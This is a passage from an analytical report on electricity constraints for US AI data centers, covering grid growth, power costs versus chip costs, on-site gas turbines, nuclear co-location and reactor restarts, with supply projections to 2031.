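The votes took place where opponents were organised enough to get a measure on the ballot, so they probably overstate the resistance elsewhere. Developers can also move, especially if they plan to train models, since a training site doesn't have to be near its users. CSIS cites industry data showing that data center capacity will more than double in 29 states, including some, such as Louisiana and Mississippi, that had almost none. But a grid study applies to only one site. A developer that loses a vote after two years of studies has to start again somewhere else, so local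 opposition can delay a project by years even if another town welcomes it.

### Howden's comparison of growth rates

The insurance broker Howden calculates that the power going to data centers has grown by an average of 19% a year since 2000, while US grid capacity has grown by only 2% a year.

Data centers took about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, by Howden's estimate. Growth of 19% on that share adds demand equal to about 1% of the grid, half of the grid's own 2% growth. The grid could therefore supply data centers' growth for 25 years even though its own growth rate was much lower.

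If data centers and grid capacity kept growing at these rates, data centers would reach about 10.5% of grid capacity around 2030, and their growth alone would then use all the capacity the grid added. This would happen sooner if AI makes data centers grow faster than 19% a year, if other customers need some of the new capacity, or if CSIS is right that the added capacity contributes little at peak times.

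Howden also calculates that data centers would have to get up to 58% of their power off the grid by 2030, about 110 GW, to keep their share of the grid at 5%. It considers this unlikely. But the share doesn't have to stay at 5%, and a rich industry could take more by outbidding other customers. The figure is mainly useful for indicating how much on-site generation developers might want.

### Flat supply and flat demand

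Slow growth in the past doesn't show that the United States can't build faster. Epoch AI argues that American power supply was flat because demand was flat, and CSIS itself reports that electricity consumption has grown by nearly 0% a year since 2007. Utilities that built many new power plants in those years would have had plants they couldn't use.

When demand did grow, supply grew with it. Electricity use last rose by 5% a year or more between the 1950s and the 1970s, as Americans bought air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines. In the United States today, 5% growth would add about 200 terawatt-hours in a year, and three years of it would cover the growth that the IEA expects from data centers worldwide between 2025 and 2030. Generation can also expand quickly without a long period of rising demand. Between 2001 and 2005, companies opened more than 220 GW of gas plants, or 44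 GW a year. At PJM's 78%, that is 34 GW of effective capacity each year, slightly more than the total rise in peak demand that PJM expects between 2024 and 2030.

Investors are again responding to higher prices. PJM's suppliers paid $14.7 billion for capacity in its 2025 auction, up from $2.2 billion a year before, and developers have since proposed 201.5 GW of new power plants. This fits Epoch AI's argument and makes a permanent shortage unlikely.

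The reply is less convincing for the next few years. Gramlich told Osmonbekov that after 25 years of little growth the industry "got out of practice on building new infrastructure", and manufacturers of transformers and gas turbines can't serve every customer at once. The gas boom of the early 2000s is also stronger evidence about generation than about delivery, because a country can build 44 GW of power plants in a year and still take eight years to build the power line that a particular data center needs.

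## Electricity's share of AI costs and what buyers will pay

The economic reply to the third premise is that AI developers can pay their way out of a power shortage. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, so a developer can outbid other users for it or pay more for a source that is available sooner. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) makes this case in full. It responds to a common view that China will win the race to advanced AI because it builds power plants faster than the United States. Epoch AI expects power shortages to delay American data centers by months, not years.

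### The yearly cost of a gigawatt

A data center that draws 1 GW continuously for a year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which cost about $0.53 billion at $60 each.

The chips and buildings cost far more than the electricity. Epoch AI estimates a typical capital cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, or $44 billion per gigawatt that reaches the servers. In October 2026 the investment research firm Bernstein estimated $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the type of chip, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it at about $50 billion the same month, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*. Most of these estimates fall between $30 billion and $45 billion, or $6 billion to $9 billion a year if spread evenly over five years.

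The table shows how the total changes with the price of electricity. Epoch AI's cost model uses a price of about $83. According to 卜 in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, Bernstein used a deliberately high price of $150 in June.

| Price per megawatt-hour | Electricity per year | Total per year | Electricity's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $0.53 billion | $6.5–9.5 billion | 6–8% |
| $83 | $0.73 billion | $6.7–9.7 billion | 8–11% |
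| $150 | $1.31 billion | $7.3–10.3 billion | 13–18% |
| $180 | $1.58 billion | $7.6–10.6 billion | 15–21% |

Tripling the price of electricity from $60 to $180 adds about $1.05 billion a year and raises the total cost by 11% to 16%. A developer with a fixed budget could then buy 10% to 14% less computing. Since computation per dollar improves by about 40% a year, this would set the developer back by four or five months of normal progress in chips.

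An aluminium smelter could not absorb a tripling of its electricity price. Electricity makes up 40% of the cost of aluminium, according to Satish Pai of the producer Hindalco, quoted in Verdict, so the metal would cost 80% more to make. A smelter with a long-term electricity contract might earn more by selling the contract to an AI company than by making aluminium.

Epoch AI has also modeled these costs in more detail, for a site with 1 GW of computing equipment. The equipment runs at 71% of its maximum power on average, and cooling and other overhead add 14% to its electricity use. The electricity then costs about $0.59 billion a year, or 7% of a total of $8.5 billion. Unlike the simple five-year calculation, the model includes the cost of financing. If the chips stay useful for only three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year and electricity's share falls below 5%. If they stay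 useful for seven, the share is a little over 8%. The model assumes all the power comes from the grid, so it leaves out the cost of on-site generation.

Epoch AI's article gives a rule of thumb that chips cost about ten times as much as power. This is consistent with the 1 GW example, where computing hardware costs $4 billion to $6 billion a year, or 8 to 12 times the electricity bill at $60 per megawatt-hour. That hardware cost is about two thirds of the capital cost, based on Epoch AI's breakdown.

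### The cost of waiting

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, compares the price of power with the revenue a developer loses while waiting for it. Its report *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) estimated that a company renting out AI computing can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, a developer would lose $2 billion to $2.4 billion in revenue if a 400-megawatt site were delayed by six months. The electricity for those six months would have cost about $0.1 billion.

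Each megawatt-hour therefore brings in roughly $1,140 to $1,370, about 20 times its cost at a price of $60. An owner whose chips are already installed would rather pay ten times the normal price for electricity than leave them idle.

Lost revenue overstates what a delay costs a developer that has not yet bought the chips. That developer also postpones $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion of capital costs, so it loses only about $0.1 billion to $1.1 billion in profit. A developer that already has chips but no power to run them is worst off.

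Whether a site can afford a tripled electricity price also depends on its profit margin. A $45 billion site that earns $10 billion a year has only about $0.5 billion left after capital costs and electricity. Tripling the price would add $1.05 billion a year and turn that profit into a loss, even though electricity would still be only 15% of the site's costs. A $30 billion site that earns $12 billion a year would still make a large profit.

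By late 2026 buyers were paying much more than SemiAnalysis had estimated, at least for computing they could use immediately. Huang valued a gigawatt at $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared this figure with disclosures from companies that build data centers and found that it matched the price of deals lasting three to six months. Buyers with contracts of five years or more paid between a quarter and just under half as much. At $40 billion a year per gigawatt, the six-month delay to a 400-megawatt site would mean forgoing $8 billion.

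SpaceX, which now owns the Colossus sites, expects revenue of $300 billion to $500 billion once 10 GW is running, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). That is $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, though it is a seller's forecast. A company that sells its own models' output can earn more from the same power. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) puts inference revenue at $100 billion per gigawatt a year, but an AI laboratory must also pay for research and training from that.

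At least one laboratory, Anthropic, pays such prices. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, in which the company reported $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026. At Huang's price, that would rent about half a gigawatt. Anthropic said this computing cost "significantly more" than the same computing under multi-year contracts, and gave the expense as a main reason for its operating loss that quarter.

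At Huang's price, buyers pay at least $20 billion more per gigawatt a year for short contracts than for long ones. This premium is nearly 40 times the electricity bill. Some of it pays for flexibility, because a buyer with a short contract can leave if demand falls. The rest pays for faster access to a complete data center, including chips, a building and a power supply, so the premium can't be used to tell which of these is scarce.

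### Cheap and abundant are different things

An input can be hard to get even when it makes up a small share of costs. In 2021 carmakers stopped assembly lines because they couldn't get chips that cost a few dollars each. They would have paid ten times as much, but the chip factories were full and no other chips would fit the circuit boards.

Chips and power are similarly hard to substitute for each other at a given site. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 1 GW but only 0.8 GW of power, so power is the binding constraint. The missing 0.2 GW would cost about $0.1 billion a year at $60 per megawatt-hour and would bring in $2 billion to $2.4 billion. The shadow price of electricity, meaning the value of one more unit of it, is therefore about 20 times the actual price in this example.

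In many markets, the actual price would rise toward the shadow price until buyers dropped out or suppliers produced more. Electricity prices do this only partly, because regulators set the rates that most households and businesses pay, and a utility can't cut off existing customers to serve a data center that would pay more. A low electricity bill may therefore mean that power is plentiful, or that a developer pays a low rate for the little power it can get.

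Higher prices have not yet ended the shortage. Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey (2026) report in *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households?* that capacity prices in PJM increased 9.3-fold. PJM's recent auctions still fell more than 6 GW short of their target. In Texas, according to Pandey and colleagues, developers were requesting tens of gigawatts a month in late 2025 but had won approval for just over one gigawatt in the previous year. Many of those requests were speculative, but the developers behind the serious ones could presumably have paid.

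AI developers can get more electricity without any new supply by outbidding other users. The United States uses about 4,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 460 GW, so 50 GW for AI would take about 11% of it. Lynette Bye suggests in *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* that data centers could buy out other customers' long-term contracts. But a developer also needs power lines that can deliver the electricity to its site, unless it builds on the land of the customer it bought out. Developers also bid against one another. If a region has 2 GW to spare and five companies want 1 GW each, higher bids only determine which two get it.

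### What money can buy within a year

Renting generators is the quickest option. According to Pandey and colleagues, xAI powered the first Colossus site with 16-megawatt gas turbines that fit on ordinary trucks and take weeks to install. It rented them to avoid the manufacturer's waiting list. This works as long as turbines are available to rent, and the first companies to try it had the best choice.

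A developer can buy a place in a manufacturer's order book for new equipment. By late 2025 the largest turbine makers were taking orders for 2028 and 2029 and selling nonrefundable reservations for later years. Epoch AI notes that many orders come from buyers outside the AI industry, who might sell their places for enough money. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power equipment, 2.5 times Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI data center capacity at the end of 2025. These orders are strong evidence that developers will pay, but the equipment supplies no power until it is delivered and installed.

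Developers choose on-site power because they can get it sooner, even though it costs more than grid power, as RaboResearch's *The sprint* (2026) also finds. Bye cites an Epoch AI estimate that building on-site power adds 20% to 40% to the cost of buying GPUs, or $4 billion to $8 billion at Bye's figure of $20 billion for a gigawatt's worth of chips. A gigawatt site would earn this back in four to ten months at SemiAnalysis's original revenue estimate, so on-site power can be worth buying if the grid connection is a year away.

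Money can also speed up construction. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that SpaceX completes buildings in four to five months and often finds power for them during construction. It moves mobile turbines between sites and is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Memphis site, partly to house construction workers. Such a company can probably keep its delays to months, as Epoch AI expects. But even SpaceX, the fastest builder, has not secured enough power for all its plans. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that it has a little over 8 GW for more than 9 GW of planned data centers.

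Permits are much harder to speed up. An air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more, even in Texas, which approves them relatively quickly. xAI partly got around this by building at the border of Tennessee and Mississippi, where it could apply in both states. Tennessee was too slow, but Mississippi let it build a gigawatt-scale power plant. A rich developer can pay for several sites and use whichever is approved first, but it can't pay an agency to skip its review, and it can't always buy off objectors. Bye describes a power line from Kansas to Indiana that holdouts among 1,700 landowners have stalled for more than a decade.

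Trained crews are also scarce. Higher wages and free housing help one developer by drawing electricians away from other projects, but training a new electrician takes years.

New factories take the longest. Pandey and colleagues trace the turbine shortage partly to blades, which must survive extreme heat. Four Western companies dominate blade production and also supply jet engine makers. These companies remember that General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001 and that orders then collapsed. In late 2025, General Electric's successor, GE Vernova, and its rival Siemens Energy planned to produce more turbines without enlarging their factories. A high price today is not enough to justify a new factory, which would need orders through the 2030s.

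AI companies could take on that risk by guaranteeing to buy turbines for many years. Epoch AI's figures suggest they could afford to, since companies plan to spend several billion dollars on gas equipment through 2028, compared with trillions on computing equipment. But a turbine factory ordered after a research cascade began would probably open too late to affect the cascade's first year or two.

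Within a year, then, money mostly determines who gets the generators and grid connections that suppliers have already planned. Buying a larger share of that supply may be enough for a cascade at a single laboratory. If its AI systems were making research much more valuable, the laboratory could outbid ordinary cloud customers for sites that already have power. If every leading laboratory tried this, prices would rise much faster than supply.

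### If chips became cheap and power did not

Electricity's share of the cost is small partly because AI chips are so expensive. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* cites a Bernstein estimate that the chip manufacturer receives only about $1.1 billion per gigawatt for making Nvidia's GB200 processors. Most of the remaining hardware spending goes to memory, networking, other equipment and the designers' profits. Competition, or AI-run chip design and production, could greatly reduce these costs.

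According to 卜, Bernstein estimated in June that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems cost $32.3 billion, plus $15 billion for the building, land and electrical equipment. The table spreads both costs over five years and shows what electricity's share would be if only the hardware became cheaper.

| Price of computing hardware | Electricity's share at $60 | Electricity's share at $180 |
|---|---|---|
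| June 2026 estimate | 5% | 14% |
| Half as much | 8% | 20% |
| One tenth as much | 13% | 30% |

Buildings usually outlast chips, and spreading the buildings' cost over 20 years instead of five raises electricity's shares in the last row to 27% and 53%. Electricity would then matter about as much to an AI developer as it does to an aluminium smelter.

Cheaper chips would also raise the price developers could pay for power. With revenue of $12 billion a year, a site at the June estimate can pay up to about $290 per megawatt-hour before it loses money. If hardware cost a tenth as much and revenue stayed the same, it could pay about $950. A power shortage would keep companies from using cheaper chips to supply much more computing, which would otherwise reduce revenue. Developers would instead bid up the price of power, and much of what they saved on chips would go to the owners of power plants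 and grid-connected sites.

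## Gas turbines and nuclear plants as ways around the grid

A developer with its own power plant can open a data center before the utility finishes the grid connection. For now, on-site generation nearly always means natural gas, because gas plants run day and night and the smaller units can be delivered by truck. Other developers have turned to nuclear plants, which also run around the clock and already have high-voltage lines. Unlike a new gas plant, a contract with a running reactor adds little to the total supply of electricity, because it mostly takes power that other customers were using.

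### Types of gas plant

In a gas turbine, fuel burns in compressed air and the hot gas spins blades that drive a generator. An aeroderivative turbine is a jet engine adapted for use on the ground. Industrial turbines work the same way, but engineers design them for stationary use, to run at lower temperatures and cost less to maintain. Piston engines work like car engines, though an 11-megawatt model can be 14 meters long. The table gives figures that Pandey and colleagues collected in December 2025.

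| Machine | Size of one unit | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months | 2–4 weeks |
| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months | weeks, for small units |
| High-speed piston engine | 3–5 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | weeks |
| Medium-speed piston engine | 7–20 MW | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months | up to 10 months |

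Most of the wait for a new gas turbine is for the manufacturer to build it. A used or refurbished industrial turbine can arrive in under a year, and a rented one sooner. Developers therefore tend to take whatever equipment they can get first. Meta's 200-megawatt plant in Ohio combines three models of turbine with 15 piston engines, a mix that will complicate maintenance throughout the plant's life.

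Fuel cells cost more, at $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. They turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They emit carbon dioxide but very little other air pollution, so permits are easier to get. Bloom Energy, the main supplier, builds 325-kilowatt units that crews can install within weeks. The cells wear out after five or six years.

Utilities usually prefer a large combined-cycle plant, which gets 50% to 80% more electricity from the same fuel by using a gas turbine's exhaust to boil water for a steam turbine. Each gas turbine can exceed 250 megawatts, and the whole plant can reach a gigawatt. Epoch AI found examples of aeroderivative turbines that cost over 50% more than their combined-cycle counterparts. But it estimated that a large combined-cycle plant takes three to four years from order to operation, compared with 18 to 24 months for small turbines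 alone. The core of a large turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and has to be moved on special barges, rail cars or trailers.

### Spare machines and batteries

The American grid has supplied power 99.93% of the time over the past decade, which leaves about six hours of outages a year. A data center with its own plant needs spare machines to match that. How many it needs depends on their size. Suppose a site draws 200 megawatts, each machine is out of service 5% of the time, and breakdowns are independent. If k machines are enough to run the site and the owner installs n, then

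chance of full power = the sum, for i from k to n, of C(n, i) × 0.95^i × 0.05^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i working machines out of n.

| Size of each machine | Machines needed to run the site | Machines needed to match the grid | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 MW | 19 | 25 | 275 MW |
| 30 MW | 7 | 11 | 330 MW |
| 200 MW | 1 | 3 | 600 MW |

Large turbines lose much of their cost advantage this way, unless the owner also has a grid connection or smaller machines as backup. Pandey and colleagues describe a typical design for a 200-megawatt site with nine 30-megawatt turbines, of which seven run, one is ready to start and one is free for maintenance. Under the assumptions above, this design would fall short of full power for about 73 hours a year. In most of those hours, the shortfall would be only 20 megawatts, a tenth of the site's demand.

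A data center for training may not need spare turbines. Large clusters of chips fail so often that training software must already handle interruptions. OpenAI's site in Abilene and xAI's in Memphis therefore started on gas turbines with few spares, using them as "bridge power" until the grid connection arrives. The turbines can then become the backup, which saves the cost of diesel generators. Research computing can tolerate interruptions too, so a laboratory in a hurry could accept a less reliable power plant than a cloud company could.

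Training also makes demand for power swing sharply, because thousands of chips start and stop calculating together. Demand can change by megawatts in less than a second, too fast for a turbine to follow. If the generators slow down or speed up too much, the frequency of the current drifts and safety switches cut the power. Heavy flywheels can smooth the swings for 5 to 30 seconds, and batteries for longer. xAI uses Tesla's large battery packs for this and for backup, but such batteries typically last two to four hours, so they cannot replace a turbine that is out for a week.

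### xAI in Memphis and Mississippi

xAI rented its first turbines in 2024 so that it could start Colossus without waiting for the grid. It added 34 truck-mounted systems with piston engines from VoltaGrid, a company that sells power from its own mobile generators. Colossus began running in September 2024, about four months after work started. A 150-megawatt grid substation followed in May 2025, so the rented machines brought that much computing forward by about eight months. By the end of 2025 xAI had more than 500 megawatts of turbines near its data centers. Epoch AI notes that it even bought a gas plant overseas to take apart and import.

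xAI also started turbines before it had permits for them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, says the company ran at least 35 turbines and other pollution sources at the Colossus site without the required permits, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). In July 2025 the county health department in Memphis gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

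The dispute then moved across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI built a larger plant for Colossus 2. In April 2026 the law center and Earthjustice, another environmental law group, sued on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. They allege xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, which form smog, and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year. Federal law generally requires a permit before construction for a new source that could emit 250 tons a year of such a pollutant.

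xAI answered that its turbines were "mobile" and therefore exempt. It also argued that the NAACP had no right to sue and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. The federal government took xAI's side and cited national security, because the military uses xAI's Grok models. xAI itself told an appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting, as it tried to pause the case.

Neither xAI nor the Justice Department has stopped the lawsuit so far. In October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that it could not end the suit (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The department then filed its own claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has that power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's arguments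 and held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air pollution rules. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

Brown's ruling matters to other developers because rented turbines save the most time when developers don't have to wait for a permit. An air permit can take a year or more, which is longer than the eight months xAI gained on its first 150 megawatts. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge in Mississippi, but any developer that copies xAI now takes a bigger legal risk.

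Fines alone may not deter anyone. ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026) links to a report that SpaceXAI faces a possible fine of $6.1 million over its construction in Mississippi. A gigawatt of AI computing that earns $10 billion a year would cover that fine in under six hours. A court order to switch off the turbines would cost far more.

### Larger plants

In October 2025 OpenAI and Oracle ordered a 2.3 GW gas plant for a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, then the largest order for on-site gas generation. VoltaGrid will supply the plant, and the campus has 1.4 GW of computing equipment. The plant must be much larger than the computing load mainly to power cooling on the hottest days, for which Texas developers add 40% to 50%. Spare generators add another 10% to 17%.

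VoltaGrid favors engines of about 4.5 megawatts, and the site would need around 510 of them. If each engine needs a minor service every 2,000 hours, crews would do about 43 services a week. The work is predictable, but it requires a larger permanent staff of mechanics than a large turbine plant would need.

Demand on this scale has attracted new suppliers. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had each won more than 400 megawatts of orders for on-site gas generation at American data centers. The shipping supplier Wärtsilä had sold 800 megawatts of engines, and Boom Supersonic, which is developing a passenger jet, had sold 1.2 gigawatts of turbines to the developer Crusoe. Doosan Enerbility of South Korea had a 1.9-gigawatt order from xAI. ServerNews reports that in 2026 Doosan overtook Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbines ordered in the United States. Buyers were evidently willing to try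 newcomers when the established manufacturers had long queues.

### How fast manufacturers can expand

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make about 85% of the world's gas turbines. In late 2025 GE Vernova planned to build 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens Energy had a capacity of about 17 GW in 2024 and planned to reach 22 GW soon and more than 30 GW by 2028 or shortly after. Epoch AI says Mitsubishi intends to double its output in two years, but Pandey and colleagues found that it had told investors of only a 30% increase.

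Orders have grown much faster. GE Vernova reported that its backlog, including reservations for production slots, rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. It reached 116 GW by the middle of 2026, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). The company signed contracts for 52 GW in the first nine months of the year and expects the backlog to reach at least 130 GW by year-end. At 24 GW a year, 130 GW would take more than five years to build. In December 2025 the large manufacturers were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. By July 2026 GE Vernova was reserving slots for 2031.

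Epoch AI is more optimistic about the manufacturers' plans. Under those plans, GE Vernova and Siemens Energy alone would build more than 200 GW of turbines by 2030, twice the 100 GW that Epoch assumes American AI will need if demand grows aggressively. But both companies sell worldwide, and the United States accounted for about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens Energy's. If turbine sales were split the same way, the two companies' planned output for 2028 would give the country about 16 GW a year, and ordinary utilities want turbines too. AI companies could cover the 100 GW with gas turbines only if they took some from other buyers.

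Data center operators may be able to buy other customers' places in the queue for turbines. Only about a fifth of GE Vernova's roughly 100 customers for gas equipment are data center operators, so most of the places belong to companies that might sell them. Manufacturers also respond to prices. GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, so the turbine costs in the table above are probably out of date. In September its chief executive said the company was speeding up its additions to gas turbine capacity by 50% that year, according to Insider Monkey's *GE Vernova (GEV) Has a $176 Billion Backlog*. The industry has worked on this scale before. General Electric's shipments in 2001 were about two and a half times what GE Vernova plans for 2028.

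Turbine blades may limit how quickly the industry can expand production again. Manufacturers cast them as single crystals of nickel alloy, with rare metals such as rhenium and yttrium. China restricts exports of yttrium, and the ceramic cores used in production are also scarce. The blade makers are much smaller than their customers and would suffer most if they built new factories and AI spending then collapsed.

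Piston engines avoid most of this problem. They run at 600 to 700°C, so nearly all their parts can be made of ordinary iron, steel and aluminum. Many factories already make similar engines for diesel backup generators, and Caterpillar plans to double its engine output between 2024 and 2030. Bloom planned to have the capacity to make 2 GW of fuel cells a year by the end of 2026, and Boom hopes to reach 2 GW of turbines a year by the end of 2028. These additions are useful for a few laboratories but small compared with the 30 GW that AI data centers worldwide already needed at the end of 2025.

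### Pipelines, permits and state rules

A gas plant also needs a pipeline. A combined-cycle plant burns roughly 0.15 billion cubic feet of gas a day per gigawatt, and turbines without the steam stage burn about 0.25 billion. Fifty gigawatts would therefore use between 7.5 and 12.5 billion cubic feet a day, or about 7% to 11% of American production. Drillers could probably supply that within a few years, but a pipeline to the site can take longer. The Mountain Valley Pipeline, which runs from West Virginia to Virginia and can carry enough gas for 8 to 13 GW, opened in 2024, ten years after its developers proposed it.

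Developers can avoid that wait by building next to a pipeline with spare capacity. Texas has many, and a pipeline that stays within one state does not need FERC's approval. This is partly why so many of the largest on-site plants are there. But developers will take the best locations first, so later projects will need longer pipelines.

Permits have already delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites in OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate project, according to Pandey and colleagues. A developer can reduce the risk of such delays by paying extra for fuel cells or for equipment that removes pollutants from the exhaust.

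Some states now require data centers to bring their own power. Delaware became the first in August 2026, as Arshad reports. Such rules may protect households from higher bills, and a developer that accepts them may face less opposition. But they also push developers who would have been willing to wait for the grid into the same queue for turbines. Howden calculates that data centers might need 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030, which is more than five years of GE Vernova's output at the rate planned for 2026. A state could ease this problem by letting developers pay for a new plant elsewhere on the grid, if the lines can carry its power to the site.

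### Taking power from a running reactor

A nuclear plant can supply a neighboring data center through a short private line. In 2024 Amazon paid $650 million for a data center campus beside Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, where it planned to take up to 960 megawatts. This arrangement, called co-location, avoids most of the usual wait for a grid connection because the heavy electrical equipment is already there.

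Connecting a data center directly to an existing nuclear plant does not produce any more electricity. If the Susquehanna plant sends Amazon 960 megawatts that used to go to the grid, the grid has 960 megawatts less for everyone else. Idle gas plants can make up the difference on a mild day but not at peak demand, so the region needs a new plant, just as it would if Amazon had connected to the grid. Susquehanna is in PJM's territory, which is already short of generation.

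Two other utilities, American Electric Power and Exelon, objected that Amazon would still depend on the grid without paying its full share of the costs. In November 2024 FERC voted two to one against letting Talen raise the plant's direct supply from 300 to 480 megawatts. Talen and Amazon changed the deal in June 2025 so that Amazon will buy up to 1,920 megawatts through the grid and pay transmission charges like other customers.

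FERC had rejected one contract without setting general rules. In December 2025 it found PJM's co-location rules unreasonably vague and ordered PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. A customer could, for example, pay for firm service only for the power it expects to draw from the grid and rely on the neighboring plant for the rest. These rulings make co-location more predictable but less attractive to developers who hoped to avoid grid charges.

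Co-location can still help a laboratory in a cascade, because it solves the problem of delivering power. If the region has enough generation but too few lines, a site beside a reactor gets power years earlier with little harm to anyone. But if the region is short of generation, any extra power the laboratory gets is taken from other customers.

A contract can also preserve supply by keeping open a reactor that would otherwise close. Meta agreed in 2025 to support the Clinton plant in Illinois for 20 years from 2027, when a state subsidy was due to end. Keeping the plant open provides about 1.1 GW more supply than closing it would, but few American reactors are at risk of closing now that electricity prices have risen.

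### Restarts, upgrades and new reactors

Restarting a closed reactor does add supply. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that was not damaged in the plant's 1979 partial meltdown. That reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Its owner, Constellation, expected to spend $1.6 billion to restore 835 megawatts of capacity, or about $1,900 per kilowatt, which is close to the price of an aeroderivative turbine. In 2025 Constellation moved the target date for the restart from 2028 to 2027.

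Few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Besides Three Mile Island, the main candidates are Palisades in Michigan, with about 800 megawatts, and Duane Arnold in Iowa, with about 615. Google agreed in 2025 to buy most of Duane Arnold's power, with a restart planned for early 2029. Together, the three would supply about 2,250 megawatts, enough for one or two of the largest data centers now under construction.

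Owners can also upgrade running reactors with better turbines or slightly more powerful fuel. In January 2026 Meta agreed to buy more than 2,100 MW from existing reactors owned by Vistra, plus 433 MW from upgrades that Vistra plans to finish in the early 2030s. Only the upgrades, about a sixth of the total, add new supply.

New large reactors will not be running soon enough to help in the next few years. The two newest in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, at a combined cost of around $35 billion. Small reactors, usually of 300 megawatts or less, are meant to be quicker to build because factories would make many of their parts. Ontario began building one in 2025 and hopes to finish it by the end of 2030. Google has an agreement with the developer Kairos for a first 50-megawatt plant in Tennessee in 2030 and 500 megawatts in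 total by 2035. Amazon and the developer X-energy aim for 5,000 megawatts by 2039.

The first reactors of a new design usually run late, so the early 2030s are a realistic date for the first few hundred megawatts and the late 2030s for many gigawatts. Irish (2026), the chief executive of a reactor company, argues in *The grid will fall short of AI's power needs* that no single source is fast, reliable and large enough. He considers flexible demand, upgrades and transmission lines worthwhile investments regardless of how demand develops.

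### Supply within one, three and five years

On-site gas will provide most of the additional power outside the grid. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of binding orders for on-site equipment, enough to meet about 65 GW of demand after an allowance for spares. If manufacturers delivered the equipment evenly over five years, data centers would gain 13 GW a year. The upper figures in the table's first row are based on this pace, and the lower ones allow for permits, pipelines and canceled projects delaying or eliminating a third or more of that capacity. The other rows are rougher judgements.

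| Source | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site gas already on order | 5–13 GW | 20–40 GW | 40–65 GW |
| Further on-site gas, if ordered now | 1–3 GW | 5–10 GW | 15–30 GW |
| Reactor restarts and upgrades | up to 0.8 GW | about 2 GW | 2–3 GW |
| Small reactors | none | none | under 0.5 GW |
| Contracts with running reactors | almost no new supply | almost no new supply | almost no new supply |

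Among new orders, only rented turbines, used machines and fuel cells could help by 2027. Engines and small turbines from expanded factories would follow by 2029.

These amounts are small for the whole industry, though large for a single laboratory. If AI's worldwide demand doubled every year from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would rise by 60 GW in 2027. On-site gas would cover at most about a quarter of that increase, and the grid would have to supply most of the rest. A laboratory that needed one more gigawatt for a research cascade could probably get it within a year by paying more than its competitors for rented machines or for a place in the queue. If it instead ordered a large combined-cycle plant and waited its turn, the turbines would arrive in 2031 and the plant would probably open in 2032 or 2033.

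## Flexible demand, off-grid solar and spreading the load

A developer that can't get a full grid connection or a gas turbine still has several ways to power its chips. It can use the existing grid except in the few hours when supply is short, build a solar plant with batteries, spread its chips across many smaller sites, or build in a country with electricity to spare.

### Unused capacity on the existing grid

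Utilities build enough power plants and lines to meet demand on the hottest afternoon or the coldest morning of the year, but most of the time customers need much less. Engineers measure the difference with the load factor, average demand divided by peak demand. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025), found load factors between 43% and 61% across the United States, with an average of 53%.

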